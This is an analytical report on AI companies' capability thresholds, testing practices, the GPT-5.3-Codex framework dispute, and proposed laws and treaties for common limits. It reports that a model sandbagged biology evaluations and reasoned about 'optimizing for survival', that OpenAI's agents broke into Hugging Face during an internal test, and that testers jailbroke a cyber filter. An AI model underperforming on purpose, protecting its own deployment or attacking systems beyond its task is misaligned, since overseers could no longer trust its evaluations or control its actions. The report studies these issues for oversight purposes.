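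The GPT-5.3-Codex report has two examples of how much effort can affect test results. GPT-5.2-thinking, an earlier model, seemed to do worse than related models on questions about hands-on biology, but it had refused or deliberately held back on 30 percent of them. To be cautious, OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In the second example, the security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on cyberattacks. The model often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular made it continue, where a less persistent tester would have recorded those attempts as failures.

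A rule could require a minimum testing effort, but hours are a poor measure of it. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks in a filter meant to block dangerous cyber requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about 10 hours. The exercises differed, and the institute's jailbreak needed repeated attempts. But OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled groups succeeded sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. A company could therefore meet a minimum number of hours with testers who were unlikely to find anything. A better rule would require testers to show competence by first reproducing a known result on an older model.

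Companies can evidently do elicitation well when they choose to. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests for autonomous research and scheming.

### Testing an earlier version

Companies update their models often and cannot repeat every test each time. Under OpenAI's framework, a model fine-tuned or compressed from one below the High threshold will "ordinarily" need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This is sensible, but it leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as a reason to believe that.

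Gallagher describes a dispute over whether Google kept its promise to run new evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

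That is an inference from the timing. If it is right, the public used a new model for seven days while Google pointed to the published evaluation of its predecessor. But if Google did run the additional evaluations, its fault was the smaller one of not publishing the results.

OpenAI was more open about a similar shortcut. Its testers attacked the cyber filter on GPT-5.2 models before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready, and OpenAI stated that the newer model would probably not change the results much. To limit such shortcuts, a rule could require a short set of tests on the exact version to be released, and a full evaluation after any large jump on a public benchmark, such as one from 31.1 to 84.6 percent. The short tests would catch a large change in ability but could easily miss a small one near a threshold.

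### Leaving internal use outside the rule

Many safeguards in OpenAI's framework apply only to models that the company releases. A model at the High level in biology needs protection against misuse "before external deployment". If only employees use it, it needs secure storage but not protection against misuse. This makes some sense, because a company knows who its employees are and can watch what they do.

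Employees are also the first people to use a company's most capable models, often before anyone understands them. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring.

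Extending the old evaluations to internal use would not have helped here, because those evaluations had missed the problem. According to OpenAI, starting small, watching closely and suspending access when something went wrong did work. A rule could require all of this, but outsiders would still depend on the company to tell them about it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that California's disclosure rules did not cover an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

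### Qualifiers and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A short phrase can greatly narrow a rule. If a policy covered only models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, a company could point to a rival's model, or to an expert with enough time and a good library, and conclude that its own model was not unique, however much it helped an attacker.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over the phrase "in conjunction with" in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February and treated it as High for cyber abilities, the first model it had launched at that level. The framework pairs that level with safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had broken its own framework, which a new Californian law, SB 53,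 obliged it to follow. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said it was "confident in our compliance".

OpenAI had already given its defence in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could seem to require these safeguards for internal use of every model at the High cyber level. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

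The disputed rule is one row of a table in the framework, with separate columns for the ability, the risk and the safeguards. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how a model that can get round its controls might undermine all the other precautions. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column as written. OpenAI reads the safeguard as a response to the risk beside it, required only when that risk is present.

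Another part of the framework points to a reading between these two. It lists the kinds of claim OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model would do no harm, including "Lack of Autonomous Capability". This suggests that OpenAI could meet the requirement by arguing in a formal report that the model lacked autonomy, but could not skip the requirement for that reason. OpenAI might then have been right about the model and still have owed the report. It admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for such a report, because the monitoring worked after the fact and could not prevent harm.

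OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High for cyber because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it accepted a lack of positive evidence. It had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes. The system card reported mixed results. American government testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. If OpenAI had applied the cyber standard to autonomy too, the safeguards might well have been required even on its own reading.

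Several outside readers rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn’t look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had described cyber as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, though it was summarizing and may have left out a condition. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because the condition is missing from the one column that sets out what OpenAI must do.

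That does not show that OpenAI knowingly evaded the rule. It may have noticed late that it had drafted the table badly, or that it had not done what the table required. In either case, by explaining on release day what the rule had always meant, OpenAI in effect revised the rule without going through a revision. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release.

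Nobody disputed that OpenAI was treating the model as High, and the company had written the rule ten months earlier. The two sides still disagreed about what the rule required, and nobody had the authority to settle the disagreement before the release. Nolan reports that the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The argument resumed after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The models involved had reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. He also thought that, on a plain reading, they had reached the Critical level, which would have called for a halt.

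But he conceded that this threshold was also qualified, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe. A model can also reach the Critical level, regardless of severity, by devising and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. People could still argue about whether the attack was novel and the target hardened. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It had promised in February to clarify what it meant about autonomy in a future version of the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing a new version.

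One remedy is to publish worked examples with the rule. If OpenAI had described a model with High cyber ability and uncertain autonomy, and stated which safeguards it needed, there would have been little to dispute. Another is to apply the stricter reading of any unclear wording until the company formally amends it. Courts often similarly interpret ambiguous terms in insurance contracts against the insurer that drafted them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead leave at least some questions of interpretation to their own staff. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the framework covers a model.

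### Arguments from marginal risk

A company can also accept that its model is dangerous but argue that it adds little to the danger from models already available. Each such argument may be sound, but the additions accumulate. Suppose each release is allowed to raise the risk by up to 5 percent over a baseline that includes all earlier releases. After 15 releases, the risk could be slightly more than double the original, even though every company kept to the limit.

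OpenAI guards against this in its biological threshold by comparing the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model cannot move the baseline. But when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies. OpenAI has promised a public announcement if it lowers its required safeguards because a rival was careless, but it is unclear whether that promise covers this more routine judgement. Neither Gallagher nor Nolan reports a case in which OpenAI used this loophole in the wording.

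A fixed baseline stops the gradual increase in principle, but testing against it gets harder every year. Hong and colleagues already had to block AI tools for the control group in their laboratory trial.

### When the model recognises the test

A developer can choose its tests fairly, put real effort into them and read its rule strictly, and the model can still make the result misleading. A model that can tell when it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave well in tests but not in use. It may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Thresholds are especially vulnerable to sandbagging because a low score keeps the restriction from applying.

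The GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes findings by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo reported that the model rarely deceived anyone covertly but sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology, even when it had not been given a goal that would explain this. In some cases its reasoning mentioned "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on Apollo's sabotage tests, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that such gains weaken any argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to do harm.

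Under OpenAI's framework, the response to sandbagging is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. Setting that limit requires estimating how much the model is holding back. A model's written reasoning can help, but it may be getting harder to read. Apollo found that only 0.55 percent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in non-Latin script, often in place of English words, but this was about 34 times the share for GPT-5. Developers can also compare test results with records of real use, though this catches the problem only after people have started using the model.

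### Outside and embedded evaluators

Choosing among tests, making a weak effort and testing an old version all depend on nobody outside the company knowing what it did. Outside testers can reduce that secrecy if the company gives them access. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent testing of a model's abilities only when it thinks a deployment warrants this, and then "when available and feasible". OpenAI has done more than this wording requires. Irregular, Apollo and the American and British government institutes had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Future of Life Institute credits the company with strong external testing.

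A tester who receives only a nearly finished model can add a result but cannot tell which other results the company left out. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company, with access to its staff, records and unreleased models, and could see all the tests, including those with unfavorable results. METR's investigation at Anthropic came close to this. METR had access to unreleased models, but Anthropic could still remove non-public evidence from the report.

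To deter gaming, an embedded evaluator would need the right to publish at least a list of the tests run, the versions tested and any change in how the company interpreted its rules. Such a list should rarely reveal trade secrets. The evaluator would also need some protection against losing access after an unwelcome report.

Even a fully independent evaluator can only check a company against the rule the company has written. Gallagher reports that Anthropic kept its more detailed policy voluntary and, to satisfy the Californian law, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor who checked Anthropic against that framework would probably find that it had complied.

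## Shared limits, red lines and law

A company that follows its own trigger restrains only itself. If it stops while its rivals continue, it falls behind, and another developer may create the same danger anyway. Whether stopping is still worthwhile depends on what the company expects its rivals to do.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause, without knowing the other's decision. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, counting safety and profit together. The other developer's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

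| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 3 | 2 |

A joint pause is the best outcome for both, but pausing alone is the worst outcome for whoever does it. If the rival will pause with probability p, pausing is worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Pausing is better only when

4p > p + 2, which means p > 2/3

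A developer that prefers a joint pause to any other outcome should therefore carry on if it thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that its rival will pause. The rival may reason the same way, and then both get 2 when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and chase a hare.

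If the rival has published a trigger, that should raise p, but the size of the increase depends on whether both companies will read the evidence the same way. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will agree that its model has reached the threshold, and an 80 percent chance that it will then pause as promised. The overall chance that it pauses is 64 percent, slightly too low to make pausing worthwhile. If the two companies had agreed beforehand which test result counts, and this raised the first figure to 95 percent, the chance of a pause would be 76 percent and pausing would be worthwhile. With more rivals, each has to be more likely to pause. If there are four, and any one of them could make the pause ineffective by continuing, each has to be about 90 percent likely to stop.

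Now suppose that continuing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first company to automate its research would take most of the market. Continuing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Even a developer that was certain its rival would pause would do better by continuing, so trust can't solve this problem, which is known as the *prisoner's dilemma*. Someone has to make continuing less attractive. A penalty of more than 2 would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does, but if a developer that continues in secret has only a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than 20.

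It isn't clear which of these games the leading developers are playing. OpenAI describes something like the stag hunt. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position. Altman argued that month that developers could start on their own. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

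Amodei's account of Anthropic's strategy implies that pausing alone is worth more than 0. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits tell them so. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If pausing alone were worth 1, the necessary chance of the rival pausing would fall from two thirds to one half. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance, which is consistent with the view that at least some of his rivals are in the second game.

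### Red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced one of the first lists of red lines in Beijing in March 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, were among the signatories. The statement has five red lines:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
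- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines.

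The scientists said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross these lines. This report calls this requirement a rule-out standard. They also wanted countries to register large models and training runs, and they acknowledged that researchers still had to develop tests for each line.

Events in 2026 showed how much work the red lines still needed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in a cyberattack that nobody had asked for. Whether they crossed the fourth line depends on whether the harm was "serious", for which the statement gives no figure. Anthropic's finding in November raises a similar question about the first line, since its models contribute heavily to improving their successors but people still approve and assist the work. The words "unduly" and "substantially" are as open to argument as the wording of the company policies. The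 statement also specifies the observations for a trigger but not what should happen once a system has crossed a line.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and several more joined later. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

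The last promise is the strongest that so many developers have made together, but each company set its own thresholds. It did get companies to write frameworks, though Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts remain voluntary. Companies have followed through less on the promise to stop. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies promised only to consider a pause, and Anthropic's version 3.0, with its competitor clauses, is hard to reconcile with a commitment that made no exception for careless rivals. No one was responsible for deciding whether a signatory had broken its promise.

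At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, but the Paris summit ended without any such thresholds.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly's high-level week, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. It launched with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. The Call has no official list of red lines because its organisers wanted governments to negotiate one, but their accompanying notes suggest candidates. Some are uses of AI, such as giving it command of nuclear weapons, letting it kill people without human control, mass surveillance, social scoring, and passing it off as human. The others concern what a system can do, such as helping to build weapons of mass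 destruction, replicating itself, disrupting critical infrastructure, or continuing to run when people try to shut it down.

By early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, there was no sign of such an agreement. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and the UN had a scientific panel to assess evidence, but neither the hotline nor the panel sets a red line. The two countries came closest to one in November 2024, before the Call existed, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that human beings should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on a way to check compliance. The EU has banned some uses on the organisers' list, including social scoring, but only within its own territory.

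Banning a use of AI is easier than banning an ability. A government already knows whether it intends to let an AI system control its missiles, and it gives up little by promising not to. To ban an ability, governments have to agree on a test, a cut-off and a margin for error, and one of them may have to give up a model that its companies have already paid for.

#### A treaty with a trigger

The *Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a proposal from late 2024, would turn the if-then commitment into international law. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. They would not have to halt anything before then, which is meant to make the treaty acceptable to governments that doubt the danger. They would also verify one another's compliance.

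The AI safety institutes of the signatory countries would decide how close to the limit a model may come. They know how to test models and, as public bodies, are independent of most developers. But each works for a government with an interest in the answer. If the American institute judged that a Chinese model had reached the limit and the Chinese institute disagreed, the treaty would need a way to break the tie, which the proposal does not provide.

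Developers could continue to train general models after the trigger if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit, such as 0.002 percent a year (one chance in 50,000), a figure taken from nuclear power. Nuclear engineers can estimate such a risk from decades of data on pumps and valves. Koessler and colleagues found nothing comparable for AI, so a regulator could hardly tell a risk of 0.002 percent from one a hundred times as large. Another objection to the treaty is that countries would race to the point of danger and only then discover whether they could stop.

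### What the law does with triggers

Existing laws mostly let developers write the triggers and then hold them to what they wrote. The laws differ in how much they specify about the contents.

The EU's *code of practice for general-purpose AI*, published in July 2025, goes furthest. Providers of models with systemic risk can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The safety and security chapter requires a provider to decide in advance how it will judge whether a risk is acceptable. The provider must define measurable *risk tiers* that describe the model's capabilities for each of four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It can add other criteria, such as estimates of risk.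 It must also include a safety margin that allows for mistakes, including failures to draw out the model's full ability.

The provider must include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so the next threshold is always written down before the model gets there. This requirement is close to the promise that Anthropic dropped in March 2025. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider may not develop, sell or use the model until it has made the risk acceptable.

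The provider still chooses the tiers and first judges whether the risk is acceptable. But it must justify both decisions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and give the office an unredacted copy of its framework. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue on providers that break the Act. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

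California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic abilities, their safeguards and their handling of risks from internal use. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

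The law sets no thresholds and doesn't require developers' own thresholds to be measurable. A developer can change its framework at any time, even to loosen a rule so that a model passes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is close to California's law as a result of the governor's amendments. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever its own framework allowed. The amendments removed that ban. New York will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a dedicated office will oversee the developers.

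#### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

When the law enforces whatever a company has promised, the company has a reason to promise less. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models. One has written that it will stop training if novices do twice as well with its model as without it, while the other has written only that it "may consider additional measures as appropriate". If both models reach that threshold and both developers keep training, only the first has broken the law. A lawyer who read both frameworks before publication would therefore advise the first developer to use the second's vaguer wording.

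Anthropic's separate framework for SB 53 is some evidence that companies respond in this way. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, takes it as proof that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. Other companies probably drew the same lesson from OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because the allegation that OpenAI had broken the law rested on a table OpenAI had written itself.

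Such laws may still be useful despite this objection. Vague wording was common before any of them applied, so they can't be its main cause. Employees, journalists and rivals can also compare a company's conduct with its published framework, and the ban on misleading statements covers some of what a vague framework leaves out. The fines are too small to explain much caution by themselves. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News, and the maximum Californian fine is about 0.001 percent of that. Companies probably worry more about lawsuits and bad publicity.

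The better response is to regulate what companies promise. The EU code partly does this by requiring measurable tiers, so a regulator can send back a framework that has none. That works only if the regulator is willing to reject a weak framework from a powerful company. A legislature could instead set minimum thresholds itself, though it would probably need to leave the details to an agency that can update them as tests go out of date.

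### The proposals of November 2026

In the space of nine days, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published three proposals for limits that would bind every leading developer.

| Proposal | What is fixed | What is left open | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 22 November | A common first limit, based partly on perplexity, that holds until monitoring reaches a milestone | The score, the other measurements and the exact milestone | Nobody named |
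| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | A limit on how far AI may surpass people, which can rise over time; a first threshold that turns on monitoring | The level, how to compare a model with people, and the safeguards required | "Society", with no particular body |
| Amodei, 30 November | Five elements of a law, including a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days and a power to halt training | The capability levels and the standards that go with them | Public authorities, with licensed auditors |

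#### A limit tied to monitoring

In his post for OpenAI, Pachocki asks for an industry standard that works as an if-then commitment. It would specify a first limit on development and what developers would "concretely" need to achieve before going beyond it. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would help define the limit. His example of an achievement is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, systems that look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning.

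He ties the limit to monitoring because he expects models to become harder to check as they improve. He thinks they will recognise tests more often and that the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment will work less well. A pause that lasts until monitoring works would address this, unlike one with a fixed end date, and would give every developer a reason to help solve the problem.

But Pachocki leaves the number for developers to agree on, though the range in which he expects new abilities might suggest a limit at about 0.70. "Successor" is also vague. A monitor that catches most of the lies engineers have planted in a test might or might not count as one. To settle this, developers would have to agree on the test, and on who runs it, before any of them reached the limit.

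#### A limit relative to people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted and extended Pachocki's idea. They want limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their argument that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could still monitor their models reliably (Anews).

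In Altman and Brockman's view, a system could be too capable even if every safeguard worked, whereas most company triggers treat an ability as acceptable once the safeguards are good enough. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

It is much less clear how anyone would apply the limit. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI regards perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds, and calls it the closest approximation to a model's IQ. But perplexity doesn't compare a model with people. A model at 0.70 predicts text better than one at 0.76, but neither figure shows whether a person could follow either model's reasoning. A more direct measure might be how often experts can find a deliberate error in the model's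 work within a given time, though OpenAI has not suggested this.

It is also unclear who would decide. Altman says that "society" will soon have to settle how much smarter than people AI should become. The essay acknowledges that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". A dispute over a limit could involve hundreds of billions of dollars, so it needs a named judge. If each developer judged for itself, the common limit would be only as strict as the most permissive developer's interpretation.

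#### Five principles for a law

Amodei's proposal says most about who would decide. Besides the waiting period, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the following:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of a model before they began training it and before they used it internally, as well as before its release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
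- A government body, or a third party with its authorisation, would test models and audit developers. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its internal use, following a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, so that they could check how a company's safety measures work in practice.
- Models above certain levels of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If one did not, the authorities could halt its training or deployment.

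The last item is a legally binding advance trigger. It corrects the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer escape the restriction by writing a vaguer promise. Amodei describes his essay as an early outline, and he does not set the levels or the standards. The power to block a model for posing an "unacceptable" risk is broader and less predictable. Officials could use it against dangers that no threshold covers, but once they had seen the model, they and its developers would argue about what is unacceptable.

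He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun one part of the plan, embedding evaluators, but he says the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

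#### The waiting period

Amodei's most precise idea is a longer version of the 14-day waiting period Anthropic has adopted. A regulator could extend the proposed period. The Straits Times quotes him as saying such a wait would prevent recursive self-improvement from "accelerating out of control".

A numerical limit that everyone can apply may still have little effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days in the model, and Anthropic's own 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can still use the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

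Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but four months is much shorter than that. If each day of waiting kept adding about two days of delay, a one-year delay would need a wait of nearly six months. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting model, and the wait is also meant to give people time to study a system before relying on it.

A regulator would also have to check that developers had waited. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, and use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days later. The auditor learns nothing about the weights from the hash but can later confirm that the model in use is the one on file. The period could start at 10 days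 and rise to 90, and the auditor could grant an exception in an emergency, for instance if a developer needed a new model to counter one already doing damage.

This establishes when the period began, but not whether the developer left the model alone during it or filed every model it had. An embedded evaluator would have to check both against records of what was running on the company's computers.

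#### Critics who want more

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's* collects objections from people who think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, said that nothing in it would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that judging models one by one cannot work, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies would then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection applies to capability triggers in general, especially those that rely on weak tests. A halt could still be useful when tests do detect a danger.

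A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. The pause would not depend on testing any particular model, but the ban would require a definition of superintelligence and someone to decide when a system was approaching it.

Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, likes much of Amodei's essay but doesn't believe that Anthropic will act on it. He says that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. He suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and then publicly asking whether Anthropic supports it. That would be a fair test, since Bullock has already said that he expects the company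 to oppose strong bills and has explained what would change his mind.

### The case against common limits

The most common argument against slowing down is that China would not slow down too. If American developers paused and Chinese ones caught up, an authoritarian government might control the most powerful AI, and the pause would have reduced American influence without reducing the danger. Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause.

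People who want a slowdown respond differently to the objection that China would catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that limits on American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. This is plausible while China is behind, but less so as the gap closes. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, which would help preserve the American lead that a slowdown would shrink.

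Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is not enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing the race.

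Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. If a year or two is enough, the United States can perhaps use its lead to work on safety and still be ahead. If it takes ten years, no lead will last that long, and only an agreement with China can help. Mowshowitz points out that the argument about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China does not join. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

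The other obstacle is the American government. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled and that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. In September, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. One serious argument for that position is that AI may bring large gains in medicine and science, which delay would postpone. A regulator with the power to halt training could also be wrong, or use that power to favour one company over another. The administration prefers voluntary measures such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

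A voluntary accord can help in a stag hunt, where companies only need confidence in one another, but it does nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by breaking the accord whatever the others do. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a law, but Trump could veto one.

Even governments that wanted a common limit might not be able to check that it was being followed. Inspectors could probably find most of the very large data centres used to train leading models, because these need so much electricity, so a limit on computing power is the easiest kind to verify. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to do more with the same computers.

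A limit on what a model can do tracks the danger more closely but is much harder to check from outside. Inspectors would need access to the model itself, which a government might regard as a military secret, and they would have to be sure they had seen everything it can do. A country could pass by showing them a weaker version. A limit on perplexity has the same problem, because a country could submit a model it had made worse at predicting the test texts.

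Verification need not be perfect if the penalty for cheating is large enough. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a one in ten chance of detection called for a penalty of more than 20. With a one in two chance, a penalty of just over 4 would be enough. Trade sanctions or the loss of access to advanced chips might be a penalty of that size for a company or a country. Governments could begin with what they can already check, such as the number of chips in large data centres, and add limits on capability as testing improves. But the countries with the most advanced models would have to admit inspectors first, and neither the American nor the Chinese government has offered to do so.
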